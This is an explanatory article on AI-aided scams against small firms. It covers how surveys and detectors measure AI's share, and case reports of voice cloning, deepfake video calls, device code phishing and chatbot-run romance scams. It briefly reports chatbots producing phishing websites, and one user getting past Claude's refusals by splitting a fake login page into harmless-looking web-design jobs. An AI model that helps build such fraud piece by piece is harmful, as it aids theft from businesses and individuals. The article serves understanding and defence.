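# AI-powered scams and phishing against small businesses: how common they are and how AI's share is measured

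## What an AI-powered scam is and what "AI's share" can mean

An AI-powered scam is a fraud carried out with generative AI, software that produces text, sound, images or video on request. The fraudster may use it to write an email in a supplier's name, imitate a manager's voice on the phone or build a copy of a bank's login page. Most of these frauds are older than the technology. Criminals were sending fake invoices and posing as chief executives years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many still do so without AI. Small firms are attractive targets because they handle payments and customer data but seldom have security staff.

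Published figures for how many of these scams involve AI vary widely. In a survey for the *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity crime, 41% of small firms that had suffered a security or data breach named an AI-powered attack as a cause. Researchers who ran text detectors on malicious emails from a commercial filter estimated that, as of April 2025, AI had written at least 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which someone poses as a boss, supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, of which only 135, about 0.5%, mention AI.

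All three figures may be accurate for what they measure, but each has a different base (the group the percentage is taken from) and reflects a different idea of what counts as using AI. Only the survey covers small firms alone.

### Types of scam

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal a password, open a harmful file or pay. Email is the usual channel, but NIST's *Phishing*, the US standards agency's guidance page for small firms, also covers text messages, phone calls, social media and postal mail. Security firms call the phone version vishing and the text-message version smishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry association that tracks these attacks, also defines phishing to include fake websites that copy a real login page to capture the victim's password.

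Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient using facts about that person or firm. Bulk phishing messages usually imitate a large company such as PayPal because many recipients may have an account there. According to TechTarget's dictionary entry *spear phishing*, the apparent sender of a spear-phishing message is more likely to be someone at the recipient's own company.

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which someone poses by email as a boss, supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The security firm Fortra, which supplies APWG's BEC figures, describes a gang that sends invoices for executive coaching together with a forged exchange between the coaching company and one of the target's own executives. Fortra found that fraudsters requested $61,732 on average in wire-transfer attempts in the second quarter of 2026, although they asked for gift cards in more than half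 of all the BEC attempts it saw. A fraudster could forge such an email exchange by hand, or more quickly with a chatbot, and the accountant who opens the invoice would have no easy way to tell which.

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not, so a cloned voice on a fraudulent call is also a deepfake.

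One fraud can fall under several of these headings. A criminal might use a phishing email to get into a supplier's mailbox, write to the supplier's customers from it, and then phone one of them in a cloned voice to hurry the payment. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so its tables would list this case as either phishing or business email compromise. Two organisations' counts of "phishing" may therefore cover different events, regardless of whether AI was used.

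### What counts as a small business

American surveys commonly use 500 employees as a shorthand cutoff for small businesses, although the US Small Business Administration sets limits by industry, some based on headcount and others on revenue. The Identity Theft Resource Center, for example, surveyed owners and executives of companies with 500 or fewer employees, including people who work alone.

The European Union defines a small enterprise much more narrowly, as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Firms with 50 to 249 staff are medium-sized. British government statistics use the same headcount bands, and some UK surveys also separate out "micro" firms with fewer than ten employees.

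The gap affects any comparison between American and British or EU surveys. About half of the respondents to the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey worked at firms with more than 50 employees, which would count as medium-sized or large in a British or EU survey. A company of 300 people has a finance department, probably some IT staff and far more inboxes than a bakery with six employees, and it will face more scams of every kind.

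### Where AI enters a scam

A fraudster can use AI at several points, and use at one of them implies nothing about the others:

- research on the target, such as who approves payments and which suppliers the firm uses;
- the wording of the email or text message, and of the replies if the victim writes back;
- the voice on a phone call or voicemail;
- the face in a video call or a recorded clip;
- the fake website that collects the password or the payment.

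Some attacks combine automated research on the target with AI-written messages. In the experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, software took each target's email address, searched the web for personal details and had a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that writes text, compose a message based on them. AI can also produce phishing websites. As early as 2023, in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues got ordinary commercial chatbots to produce working phishing attacks, including websites, without any special trick to get round the models' safeguards.

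Scams also vary in how much they use AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) compares spear-phishing campaigns that AI ran by itself, that people worked on with AI, and that people wrote alone. Everyday usage doesn't make these distinctions, so "AI-powered" can describe a scam in which a criminal only asked a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished email, or one in which software found the targets, wrote to them and answered their replies.

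The label seldom shows which of these took place. The Identity Theft Resource Center listed "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Powered Attack" as a cause respondents could choose, without specifying a kind of AI use, so one owner may have ticked it for a cloned voice and another for malicious software that had nothing to do with a scam. The FBI marks a complaint "AI related" whenever the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. The researchers who scanned emails looked only at text, so a fraud that began with an email a person wrote and succeeded through a cloned voice would count as human work in their figures.

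Saying that a scam used AI is also a weaker claim than saying that AI made it succeed. If a fraudster has a chatbot polish a fake invoice, and the accountant pays it because a real invoice from that supplier was due that week, the unpolished version might have worked equally well. Using the word "cause" in a survey question can lead respondents to say that AI made the difference. A text detector can show at most that AI was used. To measure AI's effect, researchers have to compare scams with and without AI under the same conditions.

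### Four measures of AI's share

Even with a perfect record of where AI was used, its share of small-business scams depends on what is counted. In an invented example, ten firms receive 1,000 scam messages in a year, and AI wrote 500 of them. Nine of the firms receive at least one AI-written message. Four firms lose a total of $200,000, and one of the four loses $20,000 to a scammer who used AI. AI's share is then 50% if one counts messages, 90% if one counts firms that received an AI-written message, 25% if one counts firms that lost money, and 10% if one counts the money lost.

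| What is counted | In the example | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500 of 1,000 scam messages | 50% |
| Targeted firms | 9 of 10 firms received an AI-written message | 90% |
| Victims | 1 of 4 firms that lost money | 25% |
| Losses | $20,000 of $200,000 | 10% |

The share of targeted firms is nearly always the largest, because a firm is counted after a single AI-written message. If AI wrote only 5% of all scam messages and they reached firms at random, a firm that received 20 scam messages would have a 64% chance of getting at least one written by AI (1 − 0.95²⁰). For a firm that received 100, the chance would be above 99%. Most small businesses can therefore have "faced" AI scams even when AI writes only a small share of scam messages.

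AI's share of victims depends on how well the messages work as well as on how many there are. In the example, one AI-written message in 500 led to a loss, compared with three in 500 of the rest, so AI's share of victims is lower than its share of messages. If AI made messages more persuasive than the rest, its share of victims would be higher than its share of messages. The share of losses is the least stable of the four measures because a single large theft can dominate it. If the one AI-aided scam had taken $540,000 and the others had taken the same amounts as before, AI's share of losses would have been 75%, while its share of victims would still have been 25%.

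The same effect is milder in the FBI's records. Complaints that mention AI accounted for about 0.5% of business email compromise complaints in 2025 but about 1% of the money lost, $30 million out of $3.05 billion.

Published accounts often switch between the share of victims and the share of incidents. The Identity Theft Resource Center describes its 41% as a share of victims in one place and as a share of incidents in another. The two shares would match only by chance, because about two-thirds of the victims had more than one incident in the year. The headline of CPA Practice Advisor's article about the survey, *4 in 5 Small Businesses Had Cyberattacks Last Year*, continues "and Almost Half of Those Were AI Powered", which a reader could easily take to mean almost half of the attacks.

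The 41% and the 14% therefore belong in different rows of the table. The survey's 41% is a share of breach victims, some of whom suffered no scam, and the 14% is a share of email messages. Neither is a share of losses, which is probably what an owner deciding how much to spend on protection most wants to know.

### How wrong answers shift the reported share

All of this assumes that someone knows which scams involved AI. In practice a respondent or a piece of software has to judge, and both make mistakes in two directions. Sensitivity is how often the respondent or test reports AI when the fraudster did use it. The false-positive rate is how often they report AI when the fraudster did not. Together they determine the figure that reaches the reader:

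reported share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

If 100 of 1,000 surveyed victims really met an AI-aided scam, AI's true share is 10%. With a sensitivity of 80%, 80 of those 100 correctly say AI was involved. With a false-positive rate of 20%, 180 of the other 900 wrongly say the same. The survey's estimate is then 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, which is 2.6 times the true share, and most of those 260 people are mistaken.

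The reported share can also be too low. If the true share is 50%, the sensitivity is 30% and the false-positive rate is 5%, then among 1,000 victims, 150 of the 500 hit by AI-aided scams recognise that AI was used, and 25 of the other 500 wrongly blame AI. The reported share is 17.5%, about a third of the true share.

When AI scams are rare, most of the error in a survey comes from false positives, because nearly all victims were scammed without AI and could wrongly report that it was used. With a false-positive rate of 20%, a survey would put AI's share at 20% even if no scammer had used AI. When AI scams are common, missed cases matter more. Misreporting can also distort trends, since a year of news stories about deepfakes could make victims quicker to suspect AI and so raise the reported share even if criminals used AI no more than before.

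With both error rates in hand, one can turn the formula round and recover the truth:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The estimated true share depends heavily on the error rates assumed for victims' reports. A reported 41% could come from a true share of 5% if victims recognised 60% of AI scams and mistook 40% of other scams for AI ones. It could also come from a true share of about 89% if those rates were 45% and 10%. An online questionnaire can't show which case is right because it has no independent record of what happened to each firm. By contrast, researchers who use text detectors can measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on emails from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody wrote with an LLM.

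Victims seldom know whether or how a scammer used AI, because a well-made email or phone call seems much the same whether a person or AI produced it, and they can't see the scammer's work. Many are also unsure of more basic facts. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's survey, 37% of victims had difficulty understanding what had happened and how, and 13% answered "unknown" when asked for the cause.

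The FBI has concluded from the complaints it receives that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved in scams. It bases this on investment fraud, where complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap cannot establish it, because the figures would look the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

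## Case reports: how generative AI is used in scams on firms

Case reports from police, prosecutors and AI companies describe individual frauds step by step. These investigators can sometimes see how a scammer worked, which victims rarely can. Police question staff and trace payments, prosecutors obtain notes and bank records, and AI companies can read what a customer typed into their chatbots before being banned.

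OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages: the ping (first contact), the zing (provoking a strong emotion such as fear or excitement) and the sting (the payment). AI can help at any stage, and where it helps most depends on the kind of scam.

### Cloned voices on the phone

Fraudsters were phoning accounts staff in the boss's name long before they could copy the boss's voice. The scam depended on the employee not knowing the voice well or blaming a bad line. Voice-cloning software removes much of that difficulty. It needs only a short recording of the person, according to CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Scam* (2026), a blog post from a face-recognition vendor. The recording could come from a conference talk, a promotional video or a voicemail greeting. Some programs read typed text aloud in the copied voice. Others change a live speaker's voice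 as they talk, which suits a phone call better because the fraudster can answer questions.

The fraudster also needs the name of someone who can make payments, and a reason for that person to keep quiet. The employee's mistake is to believe the voice is the boss's, which makes a strange request seem like an unusual instruction from the boss rather than a request from a stranger.

Federal prosecutors in New York described a scheme of this kind in the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which they published on 5 November 2026. They accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the alleged frauds ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and followed one pattern:

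1. A caller posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction.
2. The supposed chief executive told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were working on the same deal.
3. A fake lawyer told the employee to wire a large sum to an account that the gang controlled.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that the gang usually chose people in accounts departments. One defendant, who mainly played the lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" with lines meant to stop employees from talking to their colleagues. Heaton (2026) argues in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that the lawyer's voice was there to prevent anyone from checking the CEO's.

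AI probably mattered more in the first call than in the second. An employee may know the chief executive's voice, and a clone can fool someone who does. Hardly anyone in an accounts department knows the voice of a partner at an outside law firm, so a confident actor with a script could play the lawyer without AI. Prosecutors allege that the gang also used the technology to imitate lawyers.

ABC News lists the losses of six victims, ranging from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The other four are two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food company. The six losses add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total.

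The only public evidence that the men used AI is the prosecutors' claim. The prosecutors refer to "super intelligence" rather than AI, and their press release neither names the tools nor explains how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. The United States is still seeking the men's extradition, and Heaton reports that lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

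### Deepfake video calls

Until recently, asking for a video call was a sensible way to check an odd email. If a fraudster can fake the call, it becomes the most persuasive part of the scam. Faking a video call takes more preparation than cloning a voice, because the fraudster needs images and audio of everyone who will appear, and a pretext for the meeting.

The best-known case is the fraud on Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that it began with a phishing message to a finance employee in the Hong Kong office. According to Dezeen, the message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a "confidential transaction". The employee was suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside after joining a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other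 colleagues.

A senior police officer, Baron Chan, said that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes him as saying that the scammers had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy their voices. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, and the police received a report on 29 January 2024.

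The evidence that AI was used in this case is fairly good, because both the police and the company could question the employee, and both attributed the call to deepfakes. Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used" (HCAMag, *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed*). The firm also said that nobody had broken into its internal systems; the scammers got the money by persuading one person who had authority to send it.

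Arup's size helped the fraudsters. The firm employed more than 18,000 people in 34 offices, so a finance worker in Hong Kong could easily receive instructions from a London executive he seldom met. In a firm of eight people, the employee would expect to hear about a secret acquisition informally and could ask the owner about it in person. But an owner who appears in the firm's social media videos has already published the footage a fraudster would need.

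An AI-generated face can also help conceal a fraud that is already under way. The US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the payroll from August 2020 to May 2025 and collected his salary themselves. When they finally recorded his departure, the human resources department in Malaysia asked for a routine exit interview. According to prosecutors, the insiders recruited an impostor, and when human resources wanted a video call, he appeared with the departed employee's face, generated by an AI program.

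### Tailored phishing and business email compromise

AI saves phishers time. Tailoring an email to one person's work used to take an hour or more of reading, so criminals tended to reserve it for valuable targets. Software can now research the target and draft the message, as it did in the personalised-phishing experiment described earlier. An LLM also writes fluently in languages the fraudster doesn't speak, and it can draft replies to the recipient's questions.

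Scammers work mostly from public information, such as staff names and job titles, the format of the firm's email addresses, and the customers and suppliers named on its website. Access to a real mailbox is much more useful. A thief who can read a supplier's correspondence knows which invoices are due, for how much, and how the supplier and its customer address each other. A single message announcing new bank details may then be enough to divert a payment.

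Victims can make a mistake at two points, first by giving away a login and later by accepting changed bank details. Often a different firm makes the second mistake, and it may have done nothing careless before the payment.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of AI-run phishing, though the case concerns espionage rather than theft. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group used AI to choose and register web domains, set up the servers that sent phishing emails, send the emails and watch for people who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic found more than 20 target organisations in the group's plans and operations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies.

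The group's main technique was device code phishing, which abuses a genuine login procedure. An attacker starts to sign in to the victim's account on the attacker's own device and receives a short code. The phishing message persuades the victim to enter that code on the real login page, which gives the attacker's device access. Checking the web address does not help, because the victim never visits a fake website. In one campaign the group took email from at least eight organisations this way.

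Anthropic gives no figure for money lost, since the group wanted information rather than money. A copied mailbox would still be an ideal starting point for a fraudster attempting business email compromise. To reach hotel guests, the group also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, so a small supplier can be a target because of its customers.

Anthropic's evidence of AI use is direct, because the attackers gave their instructions to Claude. OpenAI had similar access in an October 2025 case, when it banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups and suggested Chinese intelligence interests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This links a ChatGPT account to a phishing operation but doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote any particular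 email.

In another case, OpenAI could read the drafts. Users who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese had it write English emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm, addressed to American state officials and policy analysts. Several LinkedIn profiles matched the staff listed on the firm's website, so a recipient who looked up the sender would also have found profiles of colleagues.

Published cases of ordinary payment fraud seldom include both the amount lost and proof that AI wrote the emails. Even in the Arup case, the evidence of AI concerns the video call, and a person could have written the message that started the fraud. Investigators who recover only an email, without any chatbot conversation used to draft it, have little evidence of whether AI wrote it.

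### Fake invoices, documents and websites

A convincing invoice needs the right supplier, a plausible amount and a date on which the customer expects a bill. Fraudsters usually get these details from a hacked email account or a website that reveals too much. AI can reproduce the layout, but copying an old invoice works just as well. AI helps more when the fraudster has no original to copy, such as when inventing a firm.

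Fraudsters tend to produce documents of this kind when the victim begins to hesitate, offering a licence number, a membership card or a website with staff photographs as reassurance. They need little more than a believable role and some knowledge of what papers a person in that role would have.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 on a group, very likely based in Cambodia, that offered to recover money people had lost to fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertising for at least six fake law firms and to make false attorney registration records and a New York State Bar membership card. They also produced confidentiality agreements intended to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. OpenAI linked the group to a website that posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the complaint button led to a Telegram account. The scammers promised to charge nothing until the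 victim had the money back, but then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit.

The $129 million indictment also describes a fake lawyer and a demand for secrecy, but in a scheme that targeted companies. The victims here were individuals, many of them elderly according to FBI warnings. The scammers' messages suggest that some lost thousands of dollars each, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. A small business that has lost money to a fake supplier would be an obvious target for this kind of fake law firm.

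Forgery was a minor part of the group's use of AI. Most often the scammers asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, or write replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a second Cambodian network that likewise translated its chats with ChatGPT and generated images of passports, legal notices, share purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

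Some forgeries target employers. Anthropic (2025) investigated North Korean operatives who used Claude to invent careers and portfolios, tailor their applications for remote programming jobs and prepare for interviews. Once hired, they had Claude do much of the work. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. Anthropic cites the FBI's assessment that such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The employer pays an impostor's salary and may also give them access to its systems. Public reports describe these workers at very large American companies, but a small firm that hires contractors it never meets relies on the same documents and video interviews.

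AI companies can watch customers make forgeries, but they can't always recognize them as forgeries. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or create a website may be innocent or criminal depending on its purpose. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building, among other things, a fake antivirus login page to capture passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the user split the project into small web-design jobs that each looked harmless.

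### Chatbots that keep up a conversation

Some frauds take weeks of friendly messages before anyone mentions money. The work involved has always limited them, because someone has to write the messages, remember what the victim said and reply at the right hour. A chatbot can talk to many people at once, in their own language. The scammer needs a role for the chatbot and a way to attract people, but few facts about any one target, because the targets supply them. Trust grows over the conversation, and most victims will have made several small payments before the large one.

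OpenAI's example from February 2026 is a fake dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers placed social media advertisements that led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked the men what sort of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram, where automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A "mentor" then had the men pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers invented fees to get a final payment, and one letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a nonexistent data error.

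OpenAI concluded from what the scammers typed that they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't check either claim, and scammers reporting to their supervisors have reasons to exaggerate, so the evidence of their earnings is much weaker than the evidence that they used AI.

This scam was only partly automated. The chatbot handled the opening, and people took over as the sums grew. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements played a large part in drawing victims in, and that AI-written content was not decisive on its own.

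Scammers don't have to build such a system themselves. Anthropic found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that its operators marketed for romance scams. The bot generated replies for different stages of a courtship using several companies' AI models, and the operators advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent choice. OpenAI has also banned networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It reports in *Scam operations* (2025) that they used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and keeping victims engaged.

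The victims in these chatbot cases were private individuals. In a similar scam on a firm, a chatbot could pose as a supplier and answer the bookkeeper's questions about a change of bank account promptly and politely, at any hour. The technology allows this, but the conversation would be shorter than in a romance scam, so a human fraudster could manage it too and AI would save less labour.

### Small firms in the case reports

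Reports from 2025 and 2026 contain few cases in which the victim was a small firm, and even fewer with good evidence that AI was used. Prosecutors haven't published the size of the companies in the $129 million case. Some may fall under the American small-business limit of 500 employees, but a company that can wire several million dollars on one employee's instruction is unlikely to have fewer than 50.

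*Small business owner loses $15,000 to fraudulent bank call* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026) describes a scam on Kenny Sumner, an American heating and cooling technician. Sumner was in the middle of a job when his phone showed a call that seemed to come from his bank's fraud department. The caller said the bank was trying to stop a wire transfer, sent him a six-digit code and asked him to read it back. About half an hour later, Sumner checked his account and found that $15,000 was gone.

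The call Sumner describes may have used an AI voice, but a person could have made the same call. Sumner had no reason to know a particular bank employee's voice, so there was no voice to clone. The scam relied on the displayed caller and the request for the code, and criminals were using both well before generative AI. According to the article's subheading, though, AI makes such calls harder to spot.

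In the other case, CaraComp reports that a florist in Kolkata, India, lost 120,000 rupees after a call in which a scammer used a cloned voice to fake an emergency. This is the familiar scam of impersonating a relative or friend in trouble, so it would count as an AI scam on a small-business owner but not on the business itself. The distinction may make no practical difference to a sole trader who uses one bank account for everything.

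### What cases can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that criminals use a method. The Arup case showed that faked video conferences were a real risk, and Hong Kong's police said it was the first time they had seen one in such a scheme. Cases also show the order of events, and so where a check could have interrupted the fraud. At Arup, the check was a question to headquarters, asked after the fifteenth transfer.

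Case reports can't show how often a method is used, because they don't give the total number of frauds, including those that failed or went unreported. The $129 million indictment lists six successful thefts, which could be the result of 20 attempts or 2,000.

The cases that reach the public are also unusual. Police and prosecutors have more reason to spend years on a theft of millions than on one of $15,000, and journalists prefer a famous name. The six itemised losses in the indictment average $5.3 million, about 86 times the average wire-transfer request in Fortra's figures. Arup's loss was about 1,700 times the size of Sumner's, and most losses as small as Sumner's would get local news coverage at most. In September 2026, by contrast, the technology press covered a scam in which a large Italian bank lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was dealing with a lawyer (Fadilpašić,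 2026, *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*).

AI companies select their cases too. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI notes that offenders may use different models at different points in an operation, and none of the companies can see what a criminal does with a model run on a private computer. The small number of small firms in these reports is therefore weak evidence that small firms are safe.

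Case reports can also be wrong about whether AI was used. Few people record their phone calls, so in many cases the only evidence of a cloned voice is the victim's memory. An employee who thought they heard the boss, and later learns that the boss never rang, may well conclude that the voice was AI-generated. They may be right, but the caller could also have been a good mimic, or a poor one helped by a bad line and the employee's hurry. Without a recording, investigators must look for other evidence, such as voice-cloning software on a suspect's computer.

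As in surveys, victims can miss the use of AI or wrongly blame it. News reports add another bias, because stories that mention AI are more likely to be published. Collecting more reports wouldn't correct these mistakes, because most of them lack a recording.

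## The survey behind the 41 percent figure

Case reports include too few small firms to give a rate, so estimating one requires surveying the firms. The 41% figure comes from such a survey, the Identity Theft Resource Center's *ITRC 2025 Business Impact Report* (2025). In August 2025, the Center surveyed owners and executives of firms with up to 500 employees online about the previous 12 months. The survey company SurveyMonkey selected the respondents, and 662 people completed the questionnaire.

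Of those 662, 81% reported a breach in the past year: 25% a "security breach", 23% a "data breach" and 34% both. In a separate question, 79% said they had been the target or victim of phishing, impersonation or a similar scam. Among the firms with a breach, 41.3% named an "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Powered Attack" as a root cause. The Center doesn't publish the count, but if every victim answered the question, it was about 221 out of 536, or a third of all firms surveyed.

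Mitek, which sells identity-verification software, sponsored the report and stands to gain if business owners worry about AI-generated impostors. One of its vice presidents commented on growing AI threats in the press release. Nothing published suggests that Mitek influenced the questions. Experian, which sponsored the 2024 edition, also sells fraud prevention, and that year's questionnaire did not list AI as a possible cause.

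### One tick among several

The Center asked victims, "What was the root cause(s) of the recent security or data incident?" and told them to tick everything that applied. The options were eight named causes, "unknown" and "other". The rounded results add up to about 262%, so victims ticked between two and three boxes on average. AI received about 16% of all ticks. Slightly more victims ticked "external threat actor (hacker)" (43%) and "malicious insider" (42%).

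The causes on the list overlap because a hacker is a person, ransomware is a kind of attack, a software flaw is a weakness and AI is a tool. If a criminal used a chatbot to write an email that tricked a remote worker into giving up a password, the victim could reasonably tick "hacker", "AI" and "remote worker", so the 16% isn't AI's share of attacks either.

The number of AI-aided attacks behind the 41% is unknown because the survey asked only about "the recent" incident. Every 100 victims had at least 213 incidents between them over the year, counting "four or more" as four. The published answers are consistent with AI playing a part in 19% of those incidents, if each of the 41 victims who blamed AI had only one AI-aided incident, or in 61%, if those 41 were the most frequently attacked firms and AI played a part every time.

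Before the CPA Practice Advisor headline turned the 41% into almost half of all attacks, the Center's own press release had made a similar claim, that AI was a root cause "in more than 40 percent of cyber events" (Identity Theft Resource Center, 2025). The release's subheading is more careful and claims only that people believe AI attacks are a leading cause. The newspaper story under the CPA Practice Advisor headline reported that 41% of victims had called AI "the root cause", although victims could select several causes.

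Infosecurity Magazine's *"Cyber Tax" Warning as Two-Fifths of SMBs Raise Prices After Breach* describes 81% of the survey's respondents as "the vast majority of US small businesses" and refers to the online forms as interviews.

### A new box on the list

The Identity Theft Resource Center first listed AI as a possible cause in its 2025 survey, and the figures for every other named cause fell that year. The table compares the 2025 answers with those in the Center's *ITRC Business Impact Report* (2023) and *Consumer Impact* (2024), which covers consumers and small firms.

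| Cause | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External hacker | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Malicious insider | 30% | 51% | 42% |
| Attack on a third-party vendor | 24% | 38% | 30% |
| Remote worker | 21% | 41% | 27% |
| Software flaw | 17% | 30% | 22% |
| Insecure cloud environment | 11% | 29% | 19% |
| Ransomware | 9% | 27% | 19% |
| Phishing scheme | 16% | not offered | not offered |
| Scam or fraud | 15% | not offered | not offered |
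| Business email compromise | 9% | not offered | not offered |
| AI-powered attack | not offered | not offered | 41% |
| Unknown | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Adding an option can have this effect even if nothing else has changed. People filling in a form tend to tick two or three boxes that seem right and move on, so a striking new option takes ticks from the old ones. The average number of ticks per victim fell from 2.8 in 2024 to 2.6 in 2025, even though the list had grown.

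The new AI option probably explains only part of the fall in the seven older causes, which lost 63 percentage points combined while AI gained 41. All seven 2025 figures lie between those for 2023 and 2024, so 2024 may have been an unusually high year. Because the Center surveyed a different group of people each time, it can't separate these explanations.

The Center interprets the same numbers as a "pivot" from internal risks to outside attackers with advanced technology, but its evidence is weak. Respondents chose outside hackers, attacks on vendors and ransomware less often in 2025. Among selections of the seven causes on both lists, the share for malicious insiders rose slightly, from 19% in 2024 to 21% in 2025.

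The Identity Theft Resource Center writes that external hackers "rose to 42.8 percent" and overtook insiders as the leading cause, but the report's own table shows that the hackers' share fell to that figure from 49.7 percent. Hackers overtook insiders only because the insiders' share fell slightly further. Insiders led by about three respondents in 2024 and trailed by about five in 2025.

The removal of three answer options after 2023 matters more for measuring scams. The owner of a firm that paid a fake invoice in 2025 could not select fraud or business email compromise and had to choose something like "hacker", "AI" or "other". Only 6% chose "other", so some of the AI answers may come from victims of ordinary phishing who found no closer option. The Center doesn't report how many of the people who chose AI had been scammed.

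### Who answered

SurveyMonkey used criteria set by the Center to select people from an opt-in online panel, so the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample of all small firms. In a random sample of 536 victims, a figure like 41% would have a margin of error of about four points. That margin can't be calculated for volunteers, because the people who join a panel may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody has measured.

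The questionnaire for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Small Business Impact Survey* (2025) opened with a statement that small businesses "are increasingly targeted by cyber criminals" and a warning that attacks can be devastating. Owners who had had no trouble might well have quit at that point, and those who continued had just read a reason to think of every odd email as an attack.

Nearly all respondents (97%) answered on a phone or tablet, probably without checking incident reports or insurance claims. SurveyMonkey's profile data list every respondent as owning or managing a small or medium-sized business, yet 16% answered "no" when the first question asked whether they owned or led a firm with fewer than 500 employees. Some of them may have run larger companies. The Center says the 662 met its criteria, so it presumably left out those who answered "no".

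The firms were also much larger than typical small businesses. About 49% had more than 50 employees, and only 24% had five or fewer, including sole traders. In its 2024 edition, the Identity Theft Resource Center cites the Small Business Administration's count of 33.3 million small businesses in the United States. If 49% of those had more than 50 employees, they would employ over 830 million people, more than twice the country's population. Most American small businesses must therefore be tiny, and the survey includes few of them. The Center publishes no results by firm size, so a shop owner with four staff can't see how similar firms answered.

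The mix of firm sizes in the sample also changed from year to year, which makes trends hard to interpret. Firms with more than 50 staff made up 31% of the sample in 2023 and 46% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of victims with costs above $500,000 rose from 13% to 36%. The Center noted the change in its sample in 2024 but still reported the rise in losses as a finding about small businesses.

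The breach rate has moved even more sharply, from 58% in 2021 to 43% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. The center suggests reasons for the 2022 dip, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and trouble in the cryptocurrency markets. Those may have played a part, but the 2023 result comes from only 276 qualifying people, and a different set of volunteers is at least as good an explanation.

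### Answers that are hard to believe

Among breached firms, 62.5% reported a total cost of more than $250,000. The question covered lost revenue, lost customers, legal costs, fines, insurance, marketing and improved security, so the sums go beyond what thieves took. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the firms. If breaches were equally common at firms of every size, about a third of the victims had ten or fewer staff. If none of those had costs above $250,000, about 95% of the larger victims must have.

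The survey's answers look stranger when scaled up. If 81% of 33.3 million firms had a breach, and 62.5% of those lost at least $250,000 each, the total would be over $4 trillion in one year, or roughly a seventh of US economic output. For comparison, losses in business email compromise complaints to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $123,000, and those complaints came from organisations of all sizes.

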